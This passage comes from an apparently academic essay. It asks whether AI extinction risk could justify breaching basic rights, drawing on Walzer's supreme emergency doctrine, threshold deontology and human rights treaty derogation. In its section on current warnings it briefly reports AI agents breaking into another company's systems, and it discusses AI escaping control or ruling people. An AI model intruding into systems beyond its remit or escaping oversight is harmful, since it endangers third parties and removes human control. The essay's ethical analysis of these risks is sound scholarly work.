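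The cleaners and guards at a data centre are bystanders near a threat rather than threats themselves, because the system would run without them. They may not know what the machines are doing, and an air strike would give them no time to leave.

Even if it were permissible to isolate the Farm People, it would not follow that a coalition could cut off fuel or medicine to people in a country whose government refuses AI controls. A patient in that country has not created the danger, and her death would not remove it. The coalition would be harming her to put pressure on someone else.

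### A near catastrophe and a closing last chance

The last chance to prevent a catastrophe can come years before the catastrophe itself. Suppose astronomers find that an asteroid will destroy the Earth in ten years unless engineers launch a rocket this month to deflect it. Debris from the launch will kill people on a small island, and there is no time to evacuate them. If launching the rocket is ever permissible, it surely can't matter much that the impact is ten years away, since waiting would only waste the chance to prevent it.

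This suggests that imminence matters mainly because, when a danger is distant, the evidence is usually weaker and there is still time to try something else. The asteroid's distance doesn't matter because its orbit provides the evidence and the launch date rules out the alternatives. Anyone who argues that AI is a supreme emergency because the last chance to prevent catastrophe is passing has to provide equally good evidence and show that the alternatives have run out.

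Walzer considers that the chance to prevent an attack may pass when he discusses whether a state may strike first in war. He rejects preventive war against a distant danger, because it means killing soldiers who may never have threatened anyone. But he thinks a state may strike before an attack is about to begin if it faces a "sufficient threat". This requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparations that make the intent dangerous, and a great increase in risk if the state waits.

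Walzer's example is the war of June 1967. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser announced that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. This limited the time Israel had for diplomacy, and Walzer considers its first strike on 5 June a clear case of legitimate anticipation.

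AI might meet the condition about waiting, but in most scenarios it fails the condition about intent, since developers do not mean to injure anyone. More fundamentally, Walzer relaxes the requirement of imminence to let a state attack an army that threatens it, but he says that danger neither compels nor permits the deliberate killing of innocent people "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available". A shrinking chance to prevent a catastrophe is therefore not enough on its own to justify such killing.

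Walzer does support other measures against dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. In a preface written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he argues that the earlier policy of containment, which combined an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones, had worked and was much easier to justify than war. The embargo also affected supplies of food and medicine, but he thinks a better design could have avoided this. On this view, a distant AI danger could justify inspecting data centres and restricting chip sales well before it could justify withholding medicine.

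### What current warnings show

Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction is one expert's judgement, not the result of a survey or a calculation from past cases. He has spoken of a period of a few decades, but Common Dreams repeats the figure without one. If the risk were spread evenly over 30 years, it would be between about 0.35 and 0.75 per cent a year. That would be a terrible risk for humanity to run, but it would not mean that catastrophe was imminent. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since it should grow as AI becomes more capable, so we can infer little about timing from the estimate.

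A low probability does not by itself rule out an emergency. Walzer's comparison with a jury implies that leaders must be nearly certain of the danger, but they can be certain of a danger without being certain that the disaster will happen. A person playing Russian roulette is in danger, although she will probably survive. If everyone who had studied AI agreed that the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, that might satisfy Walzer, but they don't agree. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, says that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real danger is the people who control the technology. She is not an AI researcher and may well be wrong, but a jury whose witnesses disagreed this much could not be nearly certain of the danger.

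Other warnings are about how long people have to prevent a catastrophe, rather than when it would happen. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act before it is too late. Wang wrote that what humanity does over the next year will greatly affect its future. He expects that forthcoming models could automate AI research and then improve themselves beyond human abilities (recursive self-improvement). If he is right, the date when AI can do this research without people matters more than the date of any catastrophe, because people might be unable to control what happens afterwards.

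A forecast of automated AI research is therefore a forecast of a possible deadline, but not of extinction, because an AI system could be excellent at research and still do what people tell it. Wang strongly believes a good outcome is possible. He was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, that Alpöge and the company's chatbot Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof, and even a correct one would be evidence of great mathematical ability rather than any tendency to harm people.

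Security incidents provide more direct evidence about control. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion shows that AI agents can cause real damage outside the company that runs them, which makes one step toward a runaway AI catastrophe less speculative. But the agents would also have to keep operating while people tried to shut them down, gain the means to kill on an enormous scale, and use them, and we can't infer from a break-in at one company how likely those steps are.

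Even if Hinton is right that only a year remains, that is long enough to pass a law, which is what most of the people warning about AI want. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, said action "can't wait until 2027" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that government should force it to. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating an international agreement with China.

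While measures like these remain available, AI risk does not meet Walzer's condition that leaders have no other way to avert the danger. Having little time left to act is a very good reason to hurry with ordinary measures, but it could support breaching basic rights only once those measures had failed or could no longer work in time.

### The nuclear emergency that did not end

Walzer has considered a danger of indefinite length, the Cold War threat of nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union each tried to prevent such an attack by threatening to destroy the other's cities. Walzer regards this threat as immoral because it requires a real readiness to murder millions of people. He compares it to a state that tries to stop murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, which we would find repugnant even if the state never had to carry out the threat. But he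 sees no other way for a country to defend itself against a nuclear rival, so he concludes that supreme emergency has become "a permanent condition" and that the threat is defensible for the moment.

Walzer says that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that the permission comes with a duty on governments to seize opportunities to escape the emergency, even at some risk. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that the Catholic bishops of the United States similarly gave deterrence only a "strictly conditional acceptance", as a transitional strategy on the way to disarmament.

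Walzer's reasons for accepting nuclear deterrence don't make it a precedent for permanent emergency powers over AI. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car to make people drive carefully. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer terribly, while people threatened by nuclear weapons go about their normal lives because deterrence doesn't injure or confine them. He adds that if the balance of terror had required governments to keep millions of people under restraint, the public would not have accepted it for long.

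Most of the severe measures against AI, such as detaining researchers or recording everyone continuously with Bostrom's surveillance tags, would restrain people every day. A standing threat to bomb any data centre that trained a forbidden model would be much more like nuclear deterrence, at least until someone carried it out. The nuclear case therefore gives some support to keeping up a threat for decades, but none to actually violating people's rights for that long.

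A permanent emergency also gives everyone the same permission. Walzer accepts that each new pair of nuclear rivals can justify its weapons in the same way as the first pair, although he worries about the effects on world stability. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examined six arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency, and judged most of them badly flawed. If fear of a rival's AI created a lasting emergency, every government with a feared rival could claim one, including governments whose own AI programmes frightened their rivals.

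### Climate change and emergency government

Climate change is a closer parallel because, like AI, it is a slow danger that nobody intends. Mittiga (2021) argues in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* that climate change could make authoritarian government legitimate. A government has what he calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they find acceptable, which in many countries today means respecting democracy and individual rights. Normally a government can do both. When it cannot, Mittiga thinks safety should come first, because a democracy needs people alive to take part in it.

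He points out that democracies already behave this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment, during the American Civil War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments delayed elections and severely restricted movement.

Mittiga also distinguishes two ways an emergency can be near, both of which matter for AI. Climate change is an "emergency of effects" because droughts, heatwaves and food shortages are already harming people. It is an "emergency of action" because time to prevent much worse harm is running out. He cites the UN climate panel's view that even a 50-50 chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C requires the world to become carbon neutral by 2050. Climate scientists can derive such a date from the measured effects of greenhouse gases. Nobody has a comparable way to work out when it will be too late to control AI, so Hinton's "maybe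 a year" deserves much less confidence than a climate deadline.

Mittiga considers measures such as restricting meat, censoring climate disinformation, barring people with ties to polluting industries from public office, and overturning referendums that reject climate policies. He says such measures would have to be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed. A government could not invoke a threat it had caused itself, as he thinks Chile's government did when it declared martial law against protests in 2019. He describes his argument as a warning about what delay may lead to, rather than an endorsement of authoritarianism.

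Several of these measures are alarming, but none involves killing or torturing anyone. Mittiga's argument would need a further step to justify either, and it isn't clear whether it can supply one. The safety that foundational legitimacy requires includes life and subsistence, and people need protection from their own government as well as from droughts and machines. A government that kills some of its citizens to protect the rest is putting some people's safety ahead of other people's, rather than putting safety ahead of rights.

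Critics have mostly attacked the idea that authoritarian government would help. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* uses Mittiga's terms but reaches the opposite diagnosis, arguing that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. FEE's *‘Authoritarianism’ May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022) goes further, claiming that no genuine threat to humanity requires authoritarianism or the infringement of civil liberties. That is too sweeping, since a sufficiently deadly epidemic could well require quarantine.

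*Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) gives a more useful reply. It agrees that authoritarianism is not the solution, but it doesn't treat the type of government as the main obstacle, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. Mittiga explicitly leaves open whether authoritarian governments do better on climate. If the same companies can influence both kinds of government, suspending democracy would take away voters' power to block a policy but not the companies'. AI companies are rich and have close ties to governments, so an emergency authority over AI could easily have the same problem.

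Voters may also refuse to act. Mittiga notes that they have rejected even modest carbon taxes to address climate change. Such a refusal leaves no ordinary option only if the last chance to act will pass before anyone can ask them again. Voters can change their minds, and a defeated bill can return, as Sanders intends his to. If refusal alone justified emergency measures, any losing side that was sure enough of the danger could claim a last resort. The evidence about AI is not good enough to identify when the last chance will pass.

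### Whether an emergency can last for decades

Mittiga would let a government suspend normal standards only until the threat has passed. But he also thinks a long crisis may permanently change what people regard as a legitimate use of power. If that happens, the government has replaced its rules rather than suspended them, and it has to justify the new rules to people who may live under them all their lives. It can't do so by calling the circumstances exceptional, because those people may never know any others. Mittiga notes that the United States has kept up a continuous state of exception against terrorism since 2001.

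AI could produce an even longer emergency. Once people know how to build superintelligence, they can't easily forget it, so a ban would have to last as long as anyone could break it. The emergency would have no clear endpoint, such as victory in a war or a fall in global temperatures.

A government that faces a danger for 30 years, however, has time to find other ways of meeting it, such as negotiating treaties, improving inspections and learning how to make AI safe. In Walzer's account, Britain's emergency lasted about two years and ended when better ways to defeat Germany appeared, although Germany was still dangerous. Each year therefore makes it harder for a government to claim that breaching basic rights is the only way to meet the danger, especially if it hasn't tried the alternatives.

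The danger from AI might last for decades, but a supreme emergency could exist only during short periods within that time, when catastrophe or the last chance to prevent it was close and no milder measure would work. Officials might be acting within such a period if they held an engineer without charge for three days while they recovered a stolen model that could have killed millions. They could not hold her for ten years just because somebody might still build superintelligence.

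## Threshold deontology and the size of the stakes

Walzer's doctrine does not yet cover AI risk, because governments can still try milder measures. Threshold deontology offers a different defence of premise 3, and it may permit more. On this view, whether a breach of rights is permissible depends on how much harm it would avert, and the harm doesn't have to be imminent. Extinction is about the largest harm anyone can imagine, so the view looks well suited to the override argument.

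### Three answers to one case

In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) describes a man called Janik who learns that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only by removing a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander.

A consequentialist judges acts by their results and would tell Janik to kill the bystander. The advice would be the same if the devices threatened only two people, as long as nothing else was at stake. An absolutist thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong and would tell Janik to leave the bystander alone even if millions die. A threshold (or moderate) deontologist would forbid the killing if it saved two people but permit it if it saved millions.

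Johnson contrasts Janik with Leona, a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting his organs. Most people think that Leona must not do this and that Janik may act. Threshold deontology appeals to many philosophers because it agrees with both judgements.

Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024), call absolutism and threshold deontology the only two plausible ways for a deontologist to deal with catastrophes. They regard the alternatives as evasions. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral rule to prevent a catastrophe, while Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality and that people in them simply act. Neither view helps a government that has to decide in advance what its officials may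 do.

### The rule and the height of the threshold

Let H be the harm that breaching a constraint C would avert, and let T(C) be the threshold for that constraint. The rule is then:

*Breaching C is permissible only if H > T(C).*

Breaching a right is justified only if the harm at stake passes the threshold and the breach is the only way to avert it. An absolutist in effect sets the threshold at infinity, while a simple consequentialist sets it at the harm the breach itself causes. Walzer is a threshold deontologist of a kind, although he doesn't let the number of deaths alone set the threshold.

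A fixed threshold is the same for every constraint, while a sliding one is higher for more serious violations. Alexander and Moore illustrate the sliding version by comparing stepping on a snail with stepping on a baby. The sliding version is much more plausible, because a fixed threshold high enough to protect people from murder would also forbid telling a lie to save a few lives. On a sliding scale, holding an engineer for three days needs much less justification than killing her.

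The threshold should also rise with the number of people whose rights are violated. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) discusses a puzzle from Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) in which the police may torture an innocent person only if this saves at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages and a bomb, and the police torture both his innocent brother and sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will make him talk. Alexander asks whether they have violated the rights of both siblings or only one and, if only one, whose. The natural answer is both, because torturing two people is a graver breach and needs more at stake to justify it. For the same reason, an embargo that would kill 50,000 patients has a far higher threshold than a raid that might kill two guards.

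Whether a measure is permissible may also depend on how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists think our most basic right is the right not to be used for other people's benefit without our consent. These deontologists would let a bystander divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will hit one, because the five would survive even if the one were not there. They would not let a surgeon kill a patient for his organs, because the plan depends on using his body. On this view, a raid on a data centre does not use a guard who dies in it, because the raid would work even if he were not there. An embargo on medicine does use the patients, because it works through their suffering.

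It is less clear what happens once the harm has passed the threshold. Moore compares a constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until the water spills over the top. If consequentialism then takes over completely, a government facing a large enough danger could kill one more person whenever this would save two. A better reading is that each further breach must meet the threshold separately, so a danger that justifies detaining one engineer does not by itself justify detaining all her colleagues.

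### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

In 1992 the philosopher Anthony Ellis asked readers to imagine that terrorists have hijacked a plane carrying 400 people and will blow it up unless we murder somebody else. He called murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to "Act 400". Threshold deontologists think Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the acts must change from wrong to right somewhere in between. Ellis argued that they can give no reason for putting the change at any particular number. In their view, murder is wrong in itself rather than because of its results, and there is no common scale on which to weigh that wrongness against the badness of 400 deaths.

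Alexander adds that odd things happen near the threshold. Suppose again that the police may torture someone only to save at least 100 lives, and that they begin torturing the terrorist's innocent mother. The terrorist then reveals where one of the 100 hostages is. With only 99 people still in danger, it seems the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. In another version there are only 99 hostages, so the police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb. Now that 100 people are in danger, the police may start the torture that will save them all, including the man.

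Cook replies that the police should continue in the first version, because the torture was justified as a way to save all 100 people. He says they may not lure the man into danger in the second, because they would be breaching one constraint as a means to breaching another. That seems right, and it would apply to officials who let a dangerous AI system spread until enough lives were at risk to meet the threshold for rounding up its developers.

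To answer Ellis, Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. Murdering one person might be wrong if it saved fewer than 50, permissible but optional if it saved between 50 and 100, and obligatory if it saved more. This fits the way most people are confident when the numbers are low or high but less sure in between. Cook would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgements, since he thinks threshold deontology is meant to describe common-sense morality. Alexander had already objected that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured the number 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should settle the matter.

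The range is an improvement, but averaging people's views is not, because public opinion moves with events. Bostrom predicts that voters would support mass preventive imprisonment after losing a few cities, which is all too believable. A right that weakens whenever the majority is frightened gives little protection in an emergency. Cook also accepts that thresholds may differ between cultures. A coalition enforcing AI controls could then treat a villager's right to life as easier to override because her neighbours, or perhaps the coalition's own voters, set a lower threshold.

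In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Michael Moore defends thresholds against Alexander's complaint that deontologists add them only to escape embarrassing examples. Moore replies that the same principle applies above and below the threshold, where the more stringent obligation always wins. Below it, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to prevent deaths, and above it the order reverses. This reply makes thresholds look much less like an afterthought, but it leaves open how to measure stringency. Moore accepts that deontologists must define stringency without assuming the answer they want.

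The lack of an exact threshold probably doesn't defeat threshold deontology. Someone offered a job far from her family may not know what salary would make up for the distance, but she can still know that an extra pound a year is too little. Similarly, if Janik were certain to save the human race by killing one person, the benefit would exceed any threshold that a threshold deontologist is likely to propose. The imprecision becomes a serious problem only when the benefits are uncertain.

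### Whether the view is still deontology

In 2003 Saul Smilansky argued that moderate deontologists have misnamed their theory. He imagined terrorists who will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Punishing that person might be right, he said, but nobody could decide to do it as a deontologist. He considered people who sometimes put constraints first and sometimes consequences to be pluralists. Alexander's version of the complaint is more worrying, because he says that under the theory people become resources for others once the threshold is reached.

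Cook answers that the theory gives constraints priority because its threshold is so high. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, suggested that killing an innocent person might be permissible only if it prevented about 50 deaths. Cook also thinks that a permissible breach of a constraint remains wrong in one respect, so the person who commits it should apologise or make amends.

Johnson makes a similar point by comparing Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Here Janik kills one person to save 10,001, so the net number of lives saved is the same. Claudia may feel simple delight, but we would think something was wrong with Janik if he did. Johnson says he should feel "tragic-remorse", an idea she takes from Stephen de Wijze, which means feeling guilt and anguish while knowing that the act was necessary. She denies that Janik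 acts wrongly but thinks he still owes the bystander a kind of respect, and that this shows the constraint still has force.

Johnson also argues that respect for persons, which absolutists usually cite, supports thresholds. Respecting people means leaving them alone, but also acknowledging them when a decision will affect them, and she thinks this acknowledgement is insincere unless their lives could in some circumstances change the decision. An absolutist may say he has considered the 10,001 people, but no number of them would ever lead him to harm the bystander. He could reply that he takes them seriously by doing everything for them short of murder, such as evacuating the area or searching for an engineer. This reply is fair, but very hard to believe when the only remaining choice is between one death and everyone's.

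For the override argument, what a government owes its victims matters much more than whether the theory is called deontology or consequentialism. Alexander and Moore note that the economist Amartya Sen's work suggests sliding thresholds may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on harm the agent personally causes. But on Cook's and Johnson's accounts, a person whose rights are permissibly breached still has a complaint.

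### What uncertainty does to the threshold

Threshold deontologists usually discuss people who know what will happen. Nagel wrote that the reasons for breaking a restriction must be extremely certain as well as overwhelmingly weighty. Cook says that if a terrorist under torture stopped talking after revealing 50 of 100 hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. But the police couldn't have known when they started that he would stop. Officials dealing with AI would know even less, so they need a version of threshold deontology that accounts for probabilities.

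The obvious method is to multiply. If a measure reduces the chance of a disaster by r, and the disaster would kill N people, the measure saves r × N lives on average. The rule becomes:

*Breaching C is permissible only if r × N > T(C).*

An invented threshold illustrates the problem. Suppose the constraint against killing one innocent person yields at 10,000 lives, which is 200 times Nagel's figure. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, so a killing would pass the threshold if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 10,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000, or about 1.2 in a million. If the chance was 10 per cent beforehand, it would only have to fall to about 9.9999 per cent.

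| Threshold for killing one person | Cut in extinction risk needed to pass it |
|---|---|
| 50 lives | about 6 in a billion |
| 10,000 lives | about 1.2 in a million |
| 1 million lives | about 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 100 million lives | about 1.2 in 100 |

A threshold of 10,000 lives could permit almost any measure. Suppose officials believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that killing one brilliant researcher would reduce this chance by one part in 50,000. That is a reduction of 2 in a million, which saves 16,400 lives on average, so the threshold would permit them to murder her. A rival government could use the same reasoning to murder the head of a safety agency if it believed that her rules held back careful developers and let a reckless one win. Nobody could show that either guess was wrong. Detention without trial would be even easier to justify, since its threshold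 is lower.

The table also shows why the arbitrariness objection matters after all. Raising the threshold from 50 lives to 100 million multiplies the reduction in risk needed to justify a killing by two million, and Ellis is right that nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold.

Some use of probability is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of two others, one would cure him and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should surely give him the first drug, even though she knows one of the others would be better. But Jill is weighing risks and benefits for the same patient. It doesn't follow that she may kill someone else to improve millions of people's chances very slightly.

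### A minimum probability

One possible repair is to ignore very small effects. Suppose a government may breach a basic right only if doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. Murdering the researcher would then fall short of this minimum by a factor of 500. The minimum has to apply to the effect of the measure rather than to the danger, because the danger is just as great when the measure would do nothing to reduce it.

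Officials could get around the minimum by combining measures. If a thousand killings each cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, each would fall short of the minimum when judged separately. As a single programme they would cut the risk by 1 in 100, which passes the minimum and saves 82 million lives on average. That is enough even if the threshold rises to 10 million lives to account for the thousand victims.

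Smith and Jackson (2006) point out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolutists have a very similar problem. They imagine that a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and that we can stop him only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is trying to kill them. If he is, we may shoot him in their defence, but if he isn't, we would be killing an innocent man, which an absolutist forbids.

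An absolutist who forbids every risk of killing an innocent person could hardly ever permit defensive force. She might permit shooting a skier who appears to threaten a group of people below if she is at least, say, 95 per cent sure that he is guilty. Now suppose there are two skiers above two different groups, and she is independently 96 per cent sure that each is guilty. She may shoot either one, considered separately. But she can be only about 92 per cent sure that both are guilty, so if she applies her standard to the pair, she may not shoot both.

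A government that accepts absolutism still has to think about probabilities. Abruptly shutting down a model that hospitals use has some chance of killing a patient, and an absolutist must say how large a chance is too large. A threshold deontologist could require a government to justify both its programme as a whole and each breach of rights within it. This would stop officials from including useless killings in a useful programme. It would also forbid a programme that really did need a thousand tiny contributions, but that seems acceptable when each contribution is a murder.

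### Evidence that the measure works

The more basic objection to murdering the researcher is that the officials have no idea whether it would help. The figure of one part in 50,000 is a guess. Her colleagues might finish her work, or she might have been about to discover how to make AI safer.

Legal scholars have had a similar dispute about the death penalty. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that capital punishment may be morally required if it deters enough murders. According to *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, the studies they relied on are highly suspect, and threshold deontologists need not accept their conclusion even if substantial deterrence were proven. One reason is that a state that executes someone kills on purpose, whereas a state that fails to deter a murder does not. Researchers can count executions and murders but not the extinctions a policy has prevented,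 so evidence about AI measures will have to take a different form.

Evidence that a measure would prevent a catastrophe could come from knowing in detail how it would work. Officials who hold an engineer for three days to recover a stolen model can check that the model is missing, test what a copy can do and find out what she knows. No comparable evidence supports murdering a researcher because she is brilliant. Primoratz demanded very good evidence before a government attacks civilians in a war. That demand is even more justified here because, with stakes this large, a tiny invented probability is enough to pass the threshold.

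Good evidence about a new technology may arrive too late, which is a strong reason not to apply this requirement to ordinary measures. A government can reasonably cap computing power or order a shutdown on fairly weak evidence. If it turns out to be wrong, it can usually lift the cap and compensate the company, whereas it cannot compensate someone it has killed.

### The risk that the measure creates

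A government should also subtract the harm that a measure may cause. If the measure adds a chance s of another disaster that would kill M people, the rule becomes:

*Breaching C is permissible only if (r × N) − (s × M) > T(C).*

Suppose that a missile strike on a foreign data centre would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, saving 8.2 million lives on average. If it also had a 1 in 200 chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, the strike would kill 10 million people on average. It would therefore do more harm than good, even leaving aside the threshold and the rights of the staff inside.

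Subtraction works only if officials have a reasonable idea of both risks. Detaining researchers might slow dangerous work, or it might persuade the rest to move to a secret military laboratory with fewer precautions. If a measure is estimated to reduce the risk by 2 in a million, but an unnoticed side effect raises it by 3 in a million, the measure can be expected to kill more people than it saves. This repair therefore depends on the demand for evidence, the most important of the three.

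With all three repairs, the rule is hard to satisfy but still allows some breaches. A net cut of 5 percentage points in the risk of extinction, after counting any risks the act itself created, would save 410 million lives on average. If there were excellent evidence that killing one person would achieve this, and there was no other way, a threshold deontologist should permit it, which seems correct. But it is hard to think of a realistic AI policy for which anyone could have such evidence.

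### The stakes-sensitivity principle

Philosophers who study the long-term future have debated a related principle, called stakes-sensitivity. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. They make this claim both about which actions have the best results and about what people ought to do, and they use the stakes-sensitivity principle to connect the two. Under this principle, people ought to choose an option that is at least close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraints are involved, and any personal prerogatives (permissions to favour one's own interests and projects) are minor by comparison.

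The principle's condition about side-constraints excludes the measures that the override argument is supposed to justify. The principle might imply that a rich person should fund AI safety research rather than a new museum wing, but it does not imply that a government may imprison an engineer without trial, because her right to liberty is a serious side-constraint. Justifying her imprisonment would require a separate argument that side-constraints can be overridden.

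Richard Yetter Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calls the principle extremely modest. He points out that moderate deontologists already let sufficiently high stakes override even the most serious side-constraints, so it should be much easier to accept that they can override a personal preference. He adds that good people want to act well, not merely do their duty, so they can have decisive reasons to choose the best option even if nobody calls it a duty. This argument is persuasive about how people should use their own money and time, but it doesn't support coercion, because an official who detains an engineer sacrifices her interests rather than his own.

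In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks there are strong grounds for rejecting a broader version, which he calls the Stakes Principle. It holds that when the stakes are high, both constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant, so people ought simply to do whatever is best. The principle would greatly help the override argument, but one problem is that the murdered researcher's right to life would then hardly count against any plan that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

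Karri Heikkinen objects that the Stakes Principle conflicts with views that limit how far we may add up different people's claims. On a non-aggregative view, we compare claims one person at a time. On a partially aggregative view, we may add claims up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. For example, many people think that no number of mild headaches could justify letting someone die. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with these views, including in cases that involve risk, and that its supporters would do better to argue against the views than to try to accommodate them.

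The objection applies directly to the worked example. Killing the researcher would raise each of 8.2 billion people's chance of survival by roughly 2 in a million, while she would lose her life for certain. Compared one at a time, her claim is about 500,000 times stronger than anyone else's. On a partially aggregative view, such small claims probably could not add up to outweigh hers.

A critic could answer that extinction would kill everyone, so the harm to each person would not be tiny. The result therefore depends on whether we compare people's chances beforehand or what happens to them afterwards. Comparing chances gives the more sensible verdict about the researcher, but it can't be enough on its own. A government that took 1,000 decisions, each imposing a small risk on everyone, could expose the whole population to a large risk without anybody ever having a strong complaint.

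There are also good reasons not to give up adding up harms across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if five deaths are no worse than one, there is no reason to divert a trolley from five workers towards one, and no reason not to divert it from one towards five. Samantha Brennan makes the less extreme proposal that at least one of the people who benefit must have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects that saving a million people's thumbs would then count for nothing against removing one person's arm, but all the thumbs might count if one more arm were also at risk. If extinction is certain, everybody's life is at stake, so both Brennan's proposal and a partially aggregative view would allow the numbers to count.

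### The claims of future people

The worked example counted only people alive now. If humanity survives, a thousand times as many people might yet live. If they counted equally, the cut in risk needed to justify a killing would fall from about 1.2 in a million to about 1.2 in a billion. Whether they should count equally depends partly on whether they have rights that extinction would violate.

It is hard to see how people who never exist could have rights. If everyone dies in 2040, nobody will be born in 2100 to have lost anything. The absence of those future lives may still make extinction much worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone but lets humanity recover. But a person who never exists has no complaint to set against a detained engineer's. That is a reason to leave merely possible people out of H when deciding whether to breach somebody's rights, even if their absence gives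 us a powerful reason to spend money on preventing extinction. Chappell argues that concern for the future can be concern for individuals, but a person can feel such concern without thinking it entitles her to harm anyone.

Permanent loss of control is different because future people would exist and might live under AI systems that oppressed them. Mogensen raises the non-identity problem: our choices often affect who will be born as well as how well people live. A ten-year pause in AI development would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After a few generations, almost everyone alive might be someone who would not have existed without the pause. If there were no pause, people who ended up under AI rule could not say that a pause would have made them better off, because with a pause they would never have been born.

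Mogensen concludes that there are plausible grounds for doubting that the value of a better future gives us a duty to bring it about, at least for the kinds of improvement that Greaves and MacAskill emphasise. This doubt seems too strong when the improvement is preventing oppression. A child born into slavery has a right to be free even if her parents met only because they were both enslaved. Similarly, people born under AI rule could have a complaint against those who knowingly created it, without having to show that they would otherwise have had better lives.

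If future people have rights of that kind, they also have rights against human governments. A surveillance network built to prevent an AI takeover could still be in use a century later, when nobody alive had agreed to it or remembered the danger behind it. A government that cites future generations to justify breaching the rights floor has to count what the breach might do to them.

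## What human rights treaties allow in an emergency

Threshold deontologists disagree about how much harm it takes to override a right. The governments that wrote the main human rights treaties faced a similar question, and they set different rules for different rights. A state may restrict some rights at any time if it has a good enough reason. It may suspend others, such as liberty, only in a grave emergency. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture.

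The most widely accepted of these rules is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a 1966 United Nations treaty. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, reads the article. An earlier guide, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), came out of a meeting of 31 international lawyers in Sicily in 1984. Neither document binds states as the treaty does, but both are influential, and European judges have quoted both.

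### Ordinary limits come first

Suppose a city closes its theatres for two weeks during an epidemic. The order limits freedom of assembly, so under the Siracusa Principles it must be based on a clear law that was already in force and applies to everyone. It must also pursue an aim that the treaty recognises, such as public health, and respond to a pressing need. The closure has to be proportionate and no more restrictive than its purpose requires. If a theatre owner asks a court to strike down the order, the state has the burden of justifying it.

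A state may invoke national security only to protect its existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. Public safety, another recognised aim, is broader. It covers any danger to people's lives or physical integrity, so it could apply to an accident.

Some rights have no limitation clause of this kind. The Covenant has one for freedom of movement, expression and assembly, but none for freedom from torture. The European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty by listing the only grounds on which a state may detain someone, such as a criminal conviction or a pending deportation. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the British government argued that judges should also weigh a suspect's liberty against the public's need for protection from terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument, holding that if a detention falls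 outside the listed grounds, weighing these interests cannot bring it within them.

A government that wants to hold people on other grounds therefore has to derogate. But before it can suspend a right, it must show that ordinary limits would not be enough. The UN Human Rights Committee considers ordinary limits on movement and assembly generally sufficient, even in a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident. Without this rule, a government could declare an emergency to avoid justifying each restriction.

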